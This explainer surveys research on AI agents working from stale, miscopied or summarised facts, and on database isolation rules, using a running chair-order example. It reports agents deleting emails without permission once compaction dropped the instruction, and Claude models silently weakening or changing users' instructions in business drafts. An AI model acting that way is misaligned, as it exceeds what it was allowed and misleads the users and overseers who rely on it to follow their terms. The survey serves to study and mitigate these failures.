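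In one of these tasks, which is about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one approval. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases below it. A low score on a task with a mid-task message therefore doesn't prove that the agent missed the message. Across the ten tasks, the two models earned 45.1% and 46.2% of the available points, compared with about 49% across the whole suite. Ten tasks are too few for a gap of three or four points to mean much.

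Models have since improved greatly on the full suite. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 54.8% of the points and 20.6% of tasks fully complete. By late November 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, listed 77.9% of the points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, and OpenAI used only an offline subset, so these scores can't be used to rank the models. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of its tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, roughly 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves less time for a fact to change during the task.

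These totals are weak evidence of whether the newest models notice changes. Steel.dev gives no separate score for the ten tasks with messages, and an agent could fail all ten and still complete 91% of the suite. Claude Opus 5, which failed all 16 unaided clinic bookings, still earned 70.6% of the points in Anthropic's own run.

### Changes visible only in the results

Sometimes the fact that changes is an unwritten rule, such as which customers qualify for a discount. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover such a rule and then notice that it has changed. The agent handles a series of cases in a setting such as finance or healthcare, and for each case it chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines which action earns the highest reward, based on some of the details of the case. The agent can test the rule on cases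 it invents, and it learns its reward after each batch of real cases. Partway through, the rule changes without the agent being told. Another detail replaces one of those in the rule, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues use software to ask the agent which details matter and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. The difference between the two answers shows what the agent believes has changed. They compare this with the real changes to calculate a change-recognition score. The score penalises both missed changes and invented ones, and an agent that gives the same answer twice gets no credit.

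| Model | Decision score | Test cases invented | Old tests repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 12.5 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 22.8 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42.2 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113.4 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
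| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99.0 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88.1 | 10.3 | 63.7% |

The decision score is 0% for random choices and 100% for perfect ones, and the test counts are averages per episode. Repeating an old test is the most direct way to check whether a rule still holds. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode and recognised few of the changes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most old tests but recognised fewer changes than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so recognising a change also depends on what an agent concludes from a test.

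Keeping the rule constant raised the average decision score by 6.2 points. Leaving earlier cases in view raised it by 9.4 points, even though the rule still changed. In the standard version, the software removes finished cases from the agent's context and leaves only the payoffs and the agent's own tests. The low scores are therefore partly due to missing evidence that an ordinary agent, with its history intact, might have. A price on a product page is also much easier to check than a hidden rule, because one new reading is enough.

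### Changes that only the clock suggests

When a user returns to a conversation after a week, the text may not show that time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* uses the term "temporal blindness" for an agent's failure to account for the time between messages. Such an agent may rely on an old price or waste a tool call on a fact that never changes.

Researchers tested this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Some scenarios involve facts that change quickly, as in stock trading, and others involve facts that change slowly, such as regulations. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something the earlier result could answer, such as whether a flight booking still stands. Every conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent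 should answer directly or call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which the judges had a clear preference.

Their measure averages the agent's success on the two kinds of case:

alignment = ½ × (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided)

An agent that always calls the tool scores 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, as does one that never calls it or decides by coin toss. Without time stamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a time stamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

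Without time stamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called tools too often, doing so in nearly every case, while the OpenAI and Qwen models called them too rarely and mostly answered from the old result. Adding time stamps led most models to call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new call. The models also made more calls in longer conversations. They may have been using the number of messages to estimate elapsed time, which would mislead them when a conversation with few messages spans a week.

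Longer reasoning hardly helped. The Qwen3 models quoted a time stamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts, even though every message had one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 61% of the unneeded calls came after the model had concluded that it should answer directly. The larger versions rarely acted against their own conclusions in this way.

A one-line reminder to consider elapsed time and possible changes in the environment had little or no effect, much like the reminder in the clinic. Detailed instructions with examples of when to call again worked better, but mainly for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The largest gains came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimisation. All the models trained this way improved substantially on scenarios not used in their training. None had more than 8 billion parameters,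 so the benefit for larger models is unknown.

TicToc measures agreement with people's judgement about when to check, and people can misjudge how fast a fact changes. It also leaves out the 46% of cases in which the judges were unsure or divided. The chair order could easily be one of those, since people would disagree about whether to recheck a furniture price after forty minutes. Newer models have also replaced o3, o4-mini and the others in the test.

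### Choosing what to check again

An agent could reread every fact before every action, but each reading takes a step that it could have spent on the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied how an agent should choose. In their three simulated worlds, tools, objects or routes change while the agent works, and the agent keeps a list of what it believes about each. It has a fixed number of steps and a limited number of checks. Their method, EnvProbe, gives each belief i a priority at step t:

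ρᵢ(t) = cᵢ + dᵢ(t) + sᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

In this formula, c is the importance of the fact to the task, d is how closely the next action depends on it, s is the estimated time since the last check, and u is the agent's own uncertainty. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority if the total exceeds a threshold and it has checks left. For the chairs, the unit price would rank high just before the order because the order total depends on it. The client's address would move up just before the email.

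In the world of tools, agents with EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of their beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% for agents that checked at regular intervals. Most of the gain came from the importance and dependence terms. Accuracy fell to 27.1% without importance and to 31.0% without dependence. Removing the term for the agent's own uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8%.

Self-reported uncertainty is a weak guide because an agent can be confident and wrong. Let E be the set of wrong beliefs and C the wrong beliefs about which the agent feels sure. An agent that checks only what it doubts can find at most this share of its errors:

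share found ≤ 1 − |C| / |E|

If an agent rechecks only the beliefs it doubts, and it is sure of seven of its ten wrong beliefs, it can find at most three of the errors. A stale price is likely to be among the seven, because the agent read 140 euros on the supplier's own page and has no particular reason to doubt it.

Agents with more accurate beliefs sometimes finished fewer tasks. When Song and Cai dropped the uncertainty term, the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, even though the agents knew more about their surroundings. Song and Cai attribute this trade-off to the steps used for checking. It would be less severe for an agent that can reread a price in a second than for one that has to click through several pages.

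All these results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The benefit of checking is also less certain than it appears from the abstract. In the worlds of objects and routes, reported accuracy was 38.7% for agents that never checked and 34.1% for agents with EnvProbe. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, since the same table has two different scores for agents that relied on their own uncertainty.

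## How do agents alter the facts they copy, and how can copies be kept exact?

Agents alter facts because they copy them by writing them out again. A language model generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. When an agent copies a delivery date from a supplier's page into an email, the model generates the date again, using the page in its context as a guide. It usually gets the date right, but every rewrite, summary or handover to another agent can change a digit, drop a qualification or lose an instruction. The most reliable remedy is to have ordinary software do the copying, so that the model only chooses which stored value goes where.

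### Copying one token at a time

For each position in its output, a model gives every possible token a score. In the simplest setting, it writes the token with the highest score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tracked how far the correct token leads its strongest rival:

margin = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

This margin is usually large during copying, and the model miscopies a token when the margin drops below zero. In one of their examples, a model copying a random access key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied every character around it correctly. A key with one wrong letter doesn't work, and changing one digit of an account number may produce someone else's.

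Three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) reproduced between 43% and 67% of such keys exactly. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 56% on contract clauses. That task also requires the model to find the right clause, stop at its end and put it into a set format, so miscopied words don't account for all of the other 44%.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, offer an explanation for such errors. A model could copy by position, taking the 40th character of the original as the 40th character of the copy. It could also copy by context, searching the original for the last few characters it wrote and adding whatever follows them. Copying by context goes wrong when the original repeats itself. Suppose a page lists the orders 4471-9026 and 4471-9062. Once the agent has written "4471-90", both numbers match, and it may continue with the wrong one.

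Wen and colleagues inspected small models trained to copy and found a mixture of both methods. They also proved that a model with only two layers can copy by position up to a certain length, so training seems to steer models towards the less reliable method. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made mistakes on long strings of two symbols and on lists of 200 to 500 measurements. They made more mistakes as the strings became longer or more repetitive. The test strings were deliberately repetitive, and an agent should miscopy a short item such as a price or date far less often, but it may copy the same price many times in a long task.

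### Small losses over many rewrites

Suppose that each rewrite preserves a fact with probability 99% and that a long task involves 20 rewrites. The chance that the fact survives all of them is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so 18% of facts would be wrong or missing at the end. This calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, whatever happened before. In reality, once "12 June" has become "mid-June", later rewrites may copy "mid-June" perfectly, and none of them can restore the date if the original has left the context.

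Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent rewrites a document containing 100 facts 20 times. If each fact has a separate 1% chance of being corrupted in each rewrite, nearly every task ends with about 18 wrong facts. If each rewrite instead has a 1% chance of ruining the whole document, 82% of tasks end without an error and 18% end with nothing usable. The average loss is the same, but in the second case someone who inspected three finished tasks would more often than not find nothing wrong.

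### Edits done and then undone

Measured losses are closer to the clustered pattern. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, which has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. Each edit is paired with one that reverses it, so nobody has to write model answers. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then a fresh session merges the files in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original accounts.

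A separate scoring program for each field compares the documents before and after editing. For a recipe, the program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. Ten pairs of edits make a workflow of 20 steps.

| Model | Score after 2 steps | Score after 20 steps | Score if the early rate had continued | Workflows with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
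| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

These three models did best, and they lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 was about 50%. The fourth column shows the score after two steps raised to the tenth power, the same method as in the 99% example. The real scores are higher, probably because some documents are much harder than others and lose most of their content early.

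A large loss here is a drop of at least ten points in a single pair of edits. Such losses accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many other rounds left the document almost intact. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Altered content is harder to spot because a wrong amount doesn't change the length of a ledger the way a missing line does. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

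The 25% can include arithmetic errors, as when an agent converts a ledger to euros and back, and errors made while undoing a correct first edit, so it isn't the chance that an agent will miscopy a date. Results also depend on document size. GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents with about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those with 10,000.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four scored lower than without them, by about six points on average and three for GPT 5.4. Code can move unchanged text exactly, but the models often wrote out the new files themselves. GPT 5.4 did so for 49% of its edits and relied on code alone for 45%. With tools, the models also read two to five times as much text.

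Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, responded to discussion of their paper with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for work with little human checking between steps. The test didn't measure whether users got what they wanted, and its tool setup was much simpler than a commercial product's. Microsoft puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, matching the range for the five best models in the original results. It expects verification steps and purpose-built tools to reduce these losses but doesn't estimate by how much.

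Newer models have replaced all of these and probably lose less, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Later tests use other tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with these. In *DocOps* (July 2026), agents did substantially worse on document edits that required them to keep track of more across steps. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower on combined edits than on single ones.

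### What summaries leave out

Compaction is a more drastic kind of rewrite because the summary has to leave out most of the history. Claude Code and widely used frameworks such as LangChain rely on summaries written by a model, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *RECAP* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to work through repeated compaction, prints its compaction instruction in full. The model must write a concise handover note with progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and "any critical data". It has to select the critical data before it is clear what the later steps will need.

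Summaries tend to lose exact numbers and exceptions first. Zahn and Chana's *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that records the cancer drug erlotinib as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how effective it is against each. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't find such a gap by reading the summary. An entry such as "Delivery mid-June" looks complete even when details are missing.

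Compaction can also remove instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the deleted-email incident with OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Losing the instruction therefore made a violation much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions where the instruction was lost.

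In a wider test by the same team, summaries and other shortening methods kept an average of only 17% of the instructions planted in long conversations. Wang and colleagues mainly used small downloadable models and often joined unrelated conversations to reach 100,000 tokens. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure, 81%, in real coding sessions from Claude Code users, so their result is the better guide to current coding agents. Even so, a loss of 19% in one summary is 19 times the 1% assumed above.

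The type of instruction made a large difference in those sessions:

| Instruction about | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| what to build | 6.2% |
| how to work | 35.9% |
| what not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues also gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Test scores mostly held up because the agents could reread their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, in the chairs order, the agent can look up the price again, but the manager's limit of 6,000 euros may exist only in a chat message that the next summary replaces.

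One proposed explanation is that the damage comes from rewriting rather than shortening. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) infers this from an experiment in which agents solved as many programming tasks with old tool results blanked out as with a model-written summary. This evidence is thin because, as Salle and colleagues note, both methods kept the original task prompt and so could not lose the task's rules. Wang and colleagues also found that nearly all the planted instructions disappeared when they kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting them. Shortening removes any instruction in the discarded text unless the software deliberately keeps it.

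### Claims without their conditions

A copied claim can lose the condition that made it true. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-4o summarised a programmers' forum post about playing MP3 files on Android phones. GPT-4o wrote that the player accepts any audio file, but the player supports only certain formats. Such misreadings of accurate posts made up 14 (37%) of the errors the researchers analysed.

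The same thing happens when agents condense their notes into long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48 of them, the memory kept a claim but lost its source's limits on how the agent could use it. Storing a label for those limits with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Similarly, an agent that copies a supplier's "12 June if you order by noon" needs to keep the condition with the date, because the supplier didn't promise that date for later orders.

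### Instructions the model rewrites

Some alterations are deliberate. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. A model failed if it weakened or changed an instruction without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

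Such an admission, like the agent's explanation for the 72 eggs, is weak evidence of the cause. But the changed drafts show that an agent that can copy perfectly can still send terms that differ from those in its instructions. Better copying wouldn't prevent this, but comparing the draft with the agreed terms could reveal it.

### Storing a value and passing a reference

The first safeguard is to store the value outside the text and give it a name. In *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that build statistical models, the agent names each tool's output and the software keeps it in a scratchpad. Later tools accept the name in place of the content. The designers built this for tables too large for the model to write out, but it works equally well for one date. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) applies the same principle inside a running Python program, where the model works with the stored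 objects themselves instead of generating the inputs as text, as it must in an ordinary tool call.

Code can then move the value from one tool to the next. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a model can request several tool calls at once and refer in one call to the result of another, such as "the ID of the first event in the calendar search". The software works out the order of the calls, runs the search and puts the ID into the later call, so the model never types it. These references work only within one turn of the model, so an agent that reads a date at 09:00 and uses it at 09:40 also needs a lasting store, such as a fact record.

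Someone has to decide which values the model may still type. *LIBRA* (2026), a method for building libraries of tools, lets the model write most amounts, quantities and dates itself but requires the identifier of an existing record, even a short number, to come from an earlier result. This rule suits a search for flights on a date the user has chosen, but it is too loose for the chairs email, where the date came from the supplier and the model shouldn't be free to write a different one. A better rule is that if a value came from a source of record, the model should refer to it rather than type it.

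A reference ensures that a value is copied exactly, but an agent can still choose the wrong reference. If it names the order date when it needs the delivery date, the software will insert an exact copy of the wrong date. Babu and Indukuri's lock had this weakness when it kept reusing a wrong account. Clear names such as "delivery_date_chairs" make a wrong choice less likely and easier for a person to see.

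The software also has to supply the stored facts to the model instead of relying on the model to look them up. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each summary and told the agent where it was. This never clearly improved scores, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Wang and colleagues had more success with instructions. They used a separate model call to extract the instructions from the conversation, and the software attached the list to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, and agents complied with them in 93% to 96% of test questions.

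An agent may not follow an instruction even when it is in its context. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. Software that blocks any deletion without a recorded approval doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### Quotations inserted by a program

Longer passages, such as a supplier's delivery terms, need the same protection. The model can give the numbers of the first and last sentences, and a program can copy that range from the stored page. The program needs both numbers. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that kept copying for as long as the source matched. Because the rule could not detect where the requested passage should end, it reproduced only 26% of passages exactly, half as many as the models did unaided.

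Their own method, CopyGen, controls copying while the model writes. When it detects that the output is following a passage in the source, it proposes a stretch to copy and checks it token by token against the model's scores. A small trained component corrects the margin in doubtful places, and the software outputs only the part that passes. The average share of exact copies rose from 52% to 70%, and for random keys from 55% to 88%. CopyGen needs access to the model's internal states, so it suits people who run their own models. Copying by sentence number works with any model and prevents any change to the copied text, though the model may still choose the wrong sentences.

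### Comparing the message with the records

Before a message goes out, software can check every date, amount, quantity and address in it against the fact records. It has to treat "12 June" and "12/06" as the same date. It can check a calculated figure, such as the total of 5,600 euros, by multiplying the recorded price by the recorded quantity. If a value matches no record, the software holds the message.

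A second model is a poor substitute for this comparison. When Laban and colleagues compared general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4's judgement, with their specialised scoring programs, none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. A model can still help with wording that a program can't interpret, such as "in about two weeks", but the simplest policy is to ban such phrases for facts that matter and require the recorded date.

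For the chairs email, the safeguards fit together like this:

1. At 09:00 a program reads 12 June from the supplier's page and stores it as "delivery_date_chairs", with the source, the page version and the time.
2. At 09:20 the harness summarises the conversation. The summary may reduce the date to "mid-June", but the record stays as it was, and the harness attaches its name to the new context.
3. At 09:40 the model drafts "Your 40 chairs will arrive on", followed by a reference to the record. The mail tool replaces the reference with "12 June".
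4. If the email needs the supplier's delivery terms, the model names the sentences and a program inserts them unchanged.
5. The software checks the finished email. If the model had ignored the reference and typed "15 June", the date would match no record and the email would not go out.

An exact quotation can still mislead if it omits relevant information. Suppose the supplier's page also says, "Orders of more than 30 chairs take two weeks longer." An email that quotes only the sentence with 12 June would match the record, but the date would be wrong for the client, who ordered 40 chairs. Storing the condition with the date would help if the agent recognised the condition as relevant when it read the page.

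An exact copy can also be out of date. If the supplier has since moved delivery to 26 June, the email still passes all these checks, because they compare it with the record and not with the supplier's current page.

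## What do database isolation rules guarantee about a fact that was read earlier?

The strictest database isolation rules guarantee that the facts a transaction reads are consistent with each other, but they don't always guarantee that those facts are still true when the transaction ends. Weaker rules may guarantee neither. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit, so either all its changes take effect or none do. Isolation rules determine what simultaneous transactions can see of each other's changes. Under some of these rules, an agent can read a price at 09:00, the price can change, and the agent can still record an order at the old price at 09:40 without getting an error.

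### Transactions and the chair price

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traces the idea of a transaction to contract law, where parties negotiate and then close a deal that binds them all. A database transaction either commits, making its changes permanent, or aborts, in which case the database undoes them.

Suppose the chair supplier runs its own agent, so the price list and the orders are in the same database. The agent starts a transaction at 09:00 and reads a price of 140 euros. At 09:20 a colleague tries to change the price to 155. At 09:40 the agent adds an order for 40 chairs at 140 euros each and tries to commit. The isolation rule determines what happens to the colleague's change and the agent's order.

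### Four rules applied to one price

Under read committed, each query returns data that other transactions had committed before that query began. This is the default in the PostgreSQL database, according to its *Transaction Isolation*. Querying the price again at 09:40 would return 155 euros. The database doesn't notify the agent of the change, so an agent that doesn't query again records the order at 140.

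Repeatable read guarantees that a second read of the same row in a transaction returns the same value. The traditional method is to lock every row the transaction reads and hold the locks until the transaction ends. The colleague then has to wait until after 09:40 to change the price, so 140 euros is still the real price when the order goes through. New rows can still appear, so a second search for all offers on this chair might return an extra one.

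Snapshot isolation keeps the value the same without making anyone wait. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, defined it as follows. Every read in a transaction returns the data as they stood at the transaction's start. When transaction T₁ tries to commit, the database compares the set of rows it wrote, W₁, with the set W₂ of every transaction T₂ that committed in the meantime. T₁ may commit only if, for each of them,

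W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅

The agent wrote to the orders and the colleague wrote to the price list, so their writes don't overlap and the order goes through at 140. The agent would get an error only if it also tried to change the price row. PostgreSQL uses the name "repeatable read" for snapshot isolation, so the same setting can block the colleague's update in one database and not in another.

Serializability is the strictest of the four. It requires the final data to be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, treat each transaction as a function that turns one state of the database into another, and require that some ordering π exists for which

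d_final = T_π(n) ∘ … ∘ T_π(2) ∘ T_π(1)(d_initial)

The transactions can be treated as running one at a time in any sequence, even one that differs from the sequence of commits. If the agent's transaction had run first and the colleague's second, the database would also contain an order at 140 euros and a price of 155. A serializable database may therefore accept the order, even though the price changed twenty minutes earlier. PostgreSQL does accept it, because its serializable level is snapshot isolation with extra monitoring for results that no such sequence could produce.

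Some databases guarantee more. In Firestore, a Google database, all of a transaction's reads and writes behave as if they took place at the moment of commit, according to Firebase's *Transaction serializability and isolation*. An order based on a price of 140 euros can't commit at 09:40 if the price at that moment is 155.

| Rule | Can the real price change before 09:40? | Would the agent learn of it? |
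|---|---|---|
| Read committed | yes | only by reading again |
| Repeatable read, with locks | no, the colleague has to wait | no change to learn of |
| Snapshot isolation | yes | no, a second read also returns 140 |
| Serializable, in PostgreSQL | yes | no, a second read also returns 140 |
| Serializable, in Firestore with locks | no, the colleague has to wait | no change to learn of |
| Serializable, in Firestore without locks | yes | yes, the commit fails |

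### Consistent but not current

A snapshot guarantees a consistent view of the data but not a current one. Consistency still matters because it keeps an agent from mixing old and new values. Suppose the colleague changes the price and the delivery date together, from 140 euros and 12 June to 155 euros and 26 June. Under read committed, an agent that reads the price before the change and the date after it gets 140 euros and 26 June, an offer that never existed. Berenson and colleagues call this read skew. Under snapshot isolation, the agent gets 140 euros and 12 June, which was a real offer at 09:00.

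However, rereading a fact inside a snapshot doesn't show whether it is still current. The agent could look up the price ten times and get 140 euros every time. To learn the current price, it has to end the transaction and start another. PostgreSQL's documentation also warns that applications using its serializable level should generally not treat data as valid until the transaction that read it has committed. If an agent emails a price to a client before then, the database may still cancel the transaction that read the price.

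An agent gets even less protection if each tool call opens and closes its own transaction. Isolation then applies only within each call, however strict the setting, so a fact read in one call can change before the next. Some newer agent systems avoid this by grouping several calls into one transaction.

### Spending 8,000 euros from a budget of 6,000

Under snapshot isolation, two transactions can also jointly break a rule that neither breaks alone. Suppose two purchasing agents share an office budget of 6,000 euros. The software subtracts all recorded orders from the budget to find what is left, and each agent may place an order only if the remainder covers it.

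| Time | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | reads 6,000 euros unspent | reads 6,000 euros unspent |
| 09:20 | adds a row for chairs, 4,000 euros | adds a row for desks, 4,000 euros |
| 09:25 | commits | |
| 09:26 | | commits |

Each agent added its own row, so the database finds no overlap and accepts both rows. The office has now spent 8,000 euros. If the agents had worked one after the other, the second would have found only 2,000 euros left and stopped.

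This is usually called write skew. Berenson and colleagues give a nearly identical case, in which a set of tasks may total at most eight hours. Two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Berenson and colleagues classify this case as a phantom because it involves new rows, and use "write skew" only for changes to existing rows. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives an example of write skew in this stricter sense. Two doctors are on call, and two transactions each check that there are at least two before taking a different doctor off call, which leaves none.

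A serializable database prevents the double spending because running the two agents one after the other, in either order, could not produce it. PostgreSQL would cancel one of the transactions with the message "could not serialize access due to read/write dependencies among transactions". It can catch the double spending but miss the old chair price because each agent overlooked the other's order, whereas the colleague who changed the price had not overlooked anything.

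Developers can also force a conflict by storing the unspent amount in a single row that every order must update. Both agents would then write to the same row, and the second commit would fail even under snapshot isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) recommends such designs to users of the Amazon database of the same name, which offers only snapshot isolation. It reports that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases choose serializability for live applications. A developer who connects an agent to a company database should therefore check its isolation setting before relying on it to protect a budget.

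### Locks and leases

A lock makes other transactions wait. A read lock lets others read a row but not change it, while a write lock reserves the row for one transaction. If every transaction locks whatever it reads or writes, including search results, and takes no new locks after releasing one, the outcome is always serializable. In the budget example, both agents would hold read locks on the list of orders, and each would wait for the other to release its lock before adding a row. The database resolves this deadlock by cancelling one of the transactions.

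Deadlocks are rare among short transactions, but Gray cites an analysis in which their frequency grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so transactions that touch twice as many records would deadlock 16 times as often. Long waits are the more obvious problem. Brooker and colleagues write that programs that get stuck while holding locks often contribute to instability at Amazon, and that several incident reports involved operators who had gone to lunch while holding a lock. An agent that locks a price and then waits for its manager's approval would cause the same problem.

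In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) found that the cost of locking for groups of agents that share data reached 1.6 times that of unprotected sessions with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced both.

A lease is a lock that expires, which limits how long a stuck agent can block others. Firestore's locks are similar, since a transaction loses them if it times out. But someone has to set the lease's length in advance, and it's hard to predict how long an agent will take. If the lease on the price lasts ten minutes and the agent needs forty, the colleague can change the price at 09:20. The database then has to refuse the agent's late order, or the order could go through based on the old price.

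### Read version 7, write only if it is still 7

Optimistic concurrency control lets transactions run without locks and checks for conflicts at the end. Kung and Robinson divide a transaction into three phases. In the read phase, the transaction reads data and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the database checks for conflicts with other transactions. If there are none, the write phase makes the changes public. Otherwise, the transaction starts again.

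The simplest validation is a version check. If one agent read the budget row at version 7 and another has since changed it to version 8, the database rejects the first agent's write. The check protects only the rows whose versions the software compares, so a check on the budget row would miss a change to the price.

Kung and Robinson's check covers everything the transaction read. If Rⱼ is the set of objects that transaction j read, and Wᵢ is the set that another transaction i wrote and committed in the meantime, j passes only if

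Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅

The agent read the price and the colleague changed it, so the order at 140 euros fails. Aurora DSQL uses a variant that checks for conflicts only between writes. Brooker and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the database never cancels a transaction for reading old data. That is reasonable for most web applications, but it also lets the order at the old chair price succeed. A developer can prevent this by reading the price with the SQL option FOR UPDATE, which makes the database check that row for conflicts too.

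The argument for the optimistic method is that conflicts are usually rare. If two programs each pick one of n records at random, Kung and Robinson calculate that they need a lock only about once in n transactions. The cost is the work that a failed transaction throws away, and this grows quickly with its length. If a record changes at random times, on average once every m minutes, the chance that it stays the same for t minutes is

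P = e^(−t/m)

If a record changes once an hour on average, a one-second transaction fails about once in 3,600 attempts, while a forty-minute one fails about half the time. If the record changes every ten minutes, the forty-minute transaction succeeds less than 2% of the time. Berenson and colleagues likewise expected long updates to fail when they compete with many short ones. Kung and Robinson's remedy for a transaction that keeps failing is to run it once while all other writers wait, which is impractical if it takes forty minutes.

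For an agent, the discarded work includes the model's output. Khan found only a small increase in token use, about 8% in one of three kinds of task, with no clear difference in the other two. Those operations lasted seconds to minutes, so a forty-minute task could lose far more work.

According to Firebase, Firestore's software automatically retries a failed transaction. The new order will be correct if the retried code reads the price again and recalculates the total. But if the model has already put "140" in the request, the retry can commit the same old price without triggering another conflict.

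### Sagas and the email that can't be unsent

Locks and optimistic checks both work best for short transactions, and Gray wrote in 1981 that typical ones lasted a second or two. For work that takes hours or days, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step except the last has a compensating transaction, C, that reverses its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

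T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

For the chairs, T₁ might reserve 5,600 euros of the budget, T₂ might place the order, and T₃ might book someone to assemble them. If nobody is available, C₂ cancels the order and C₁ releases the money.

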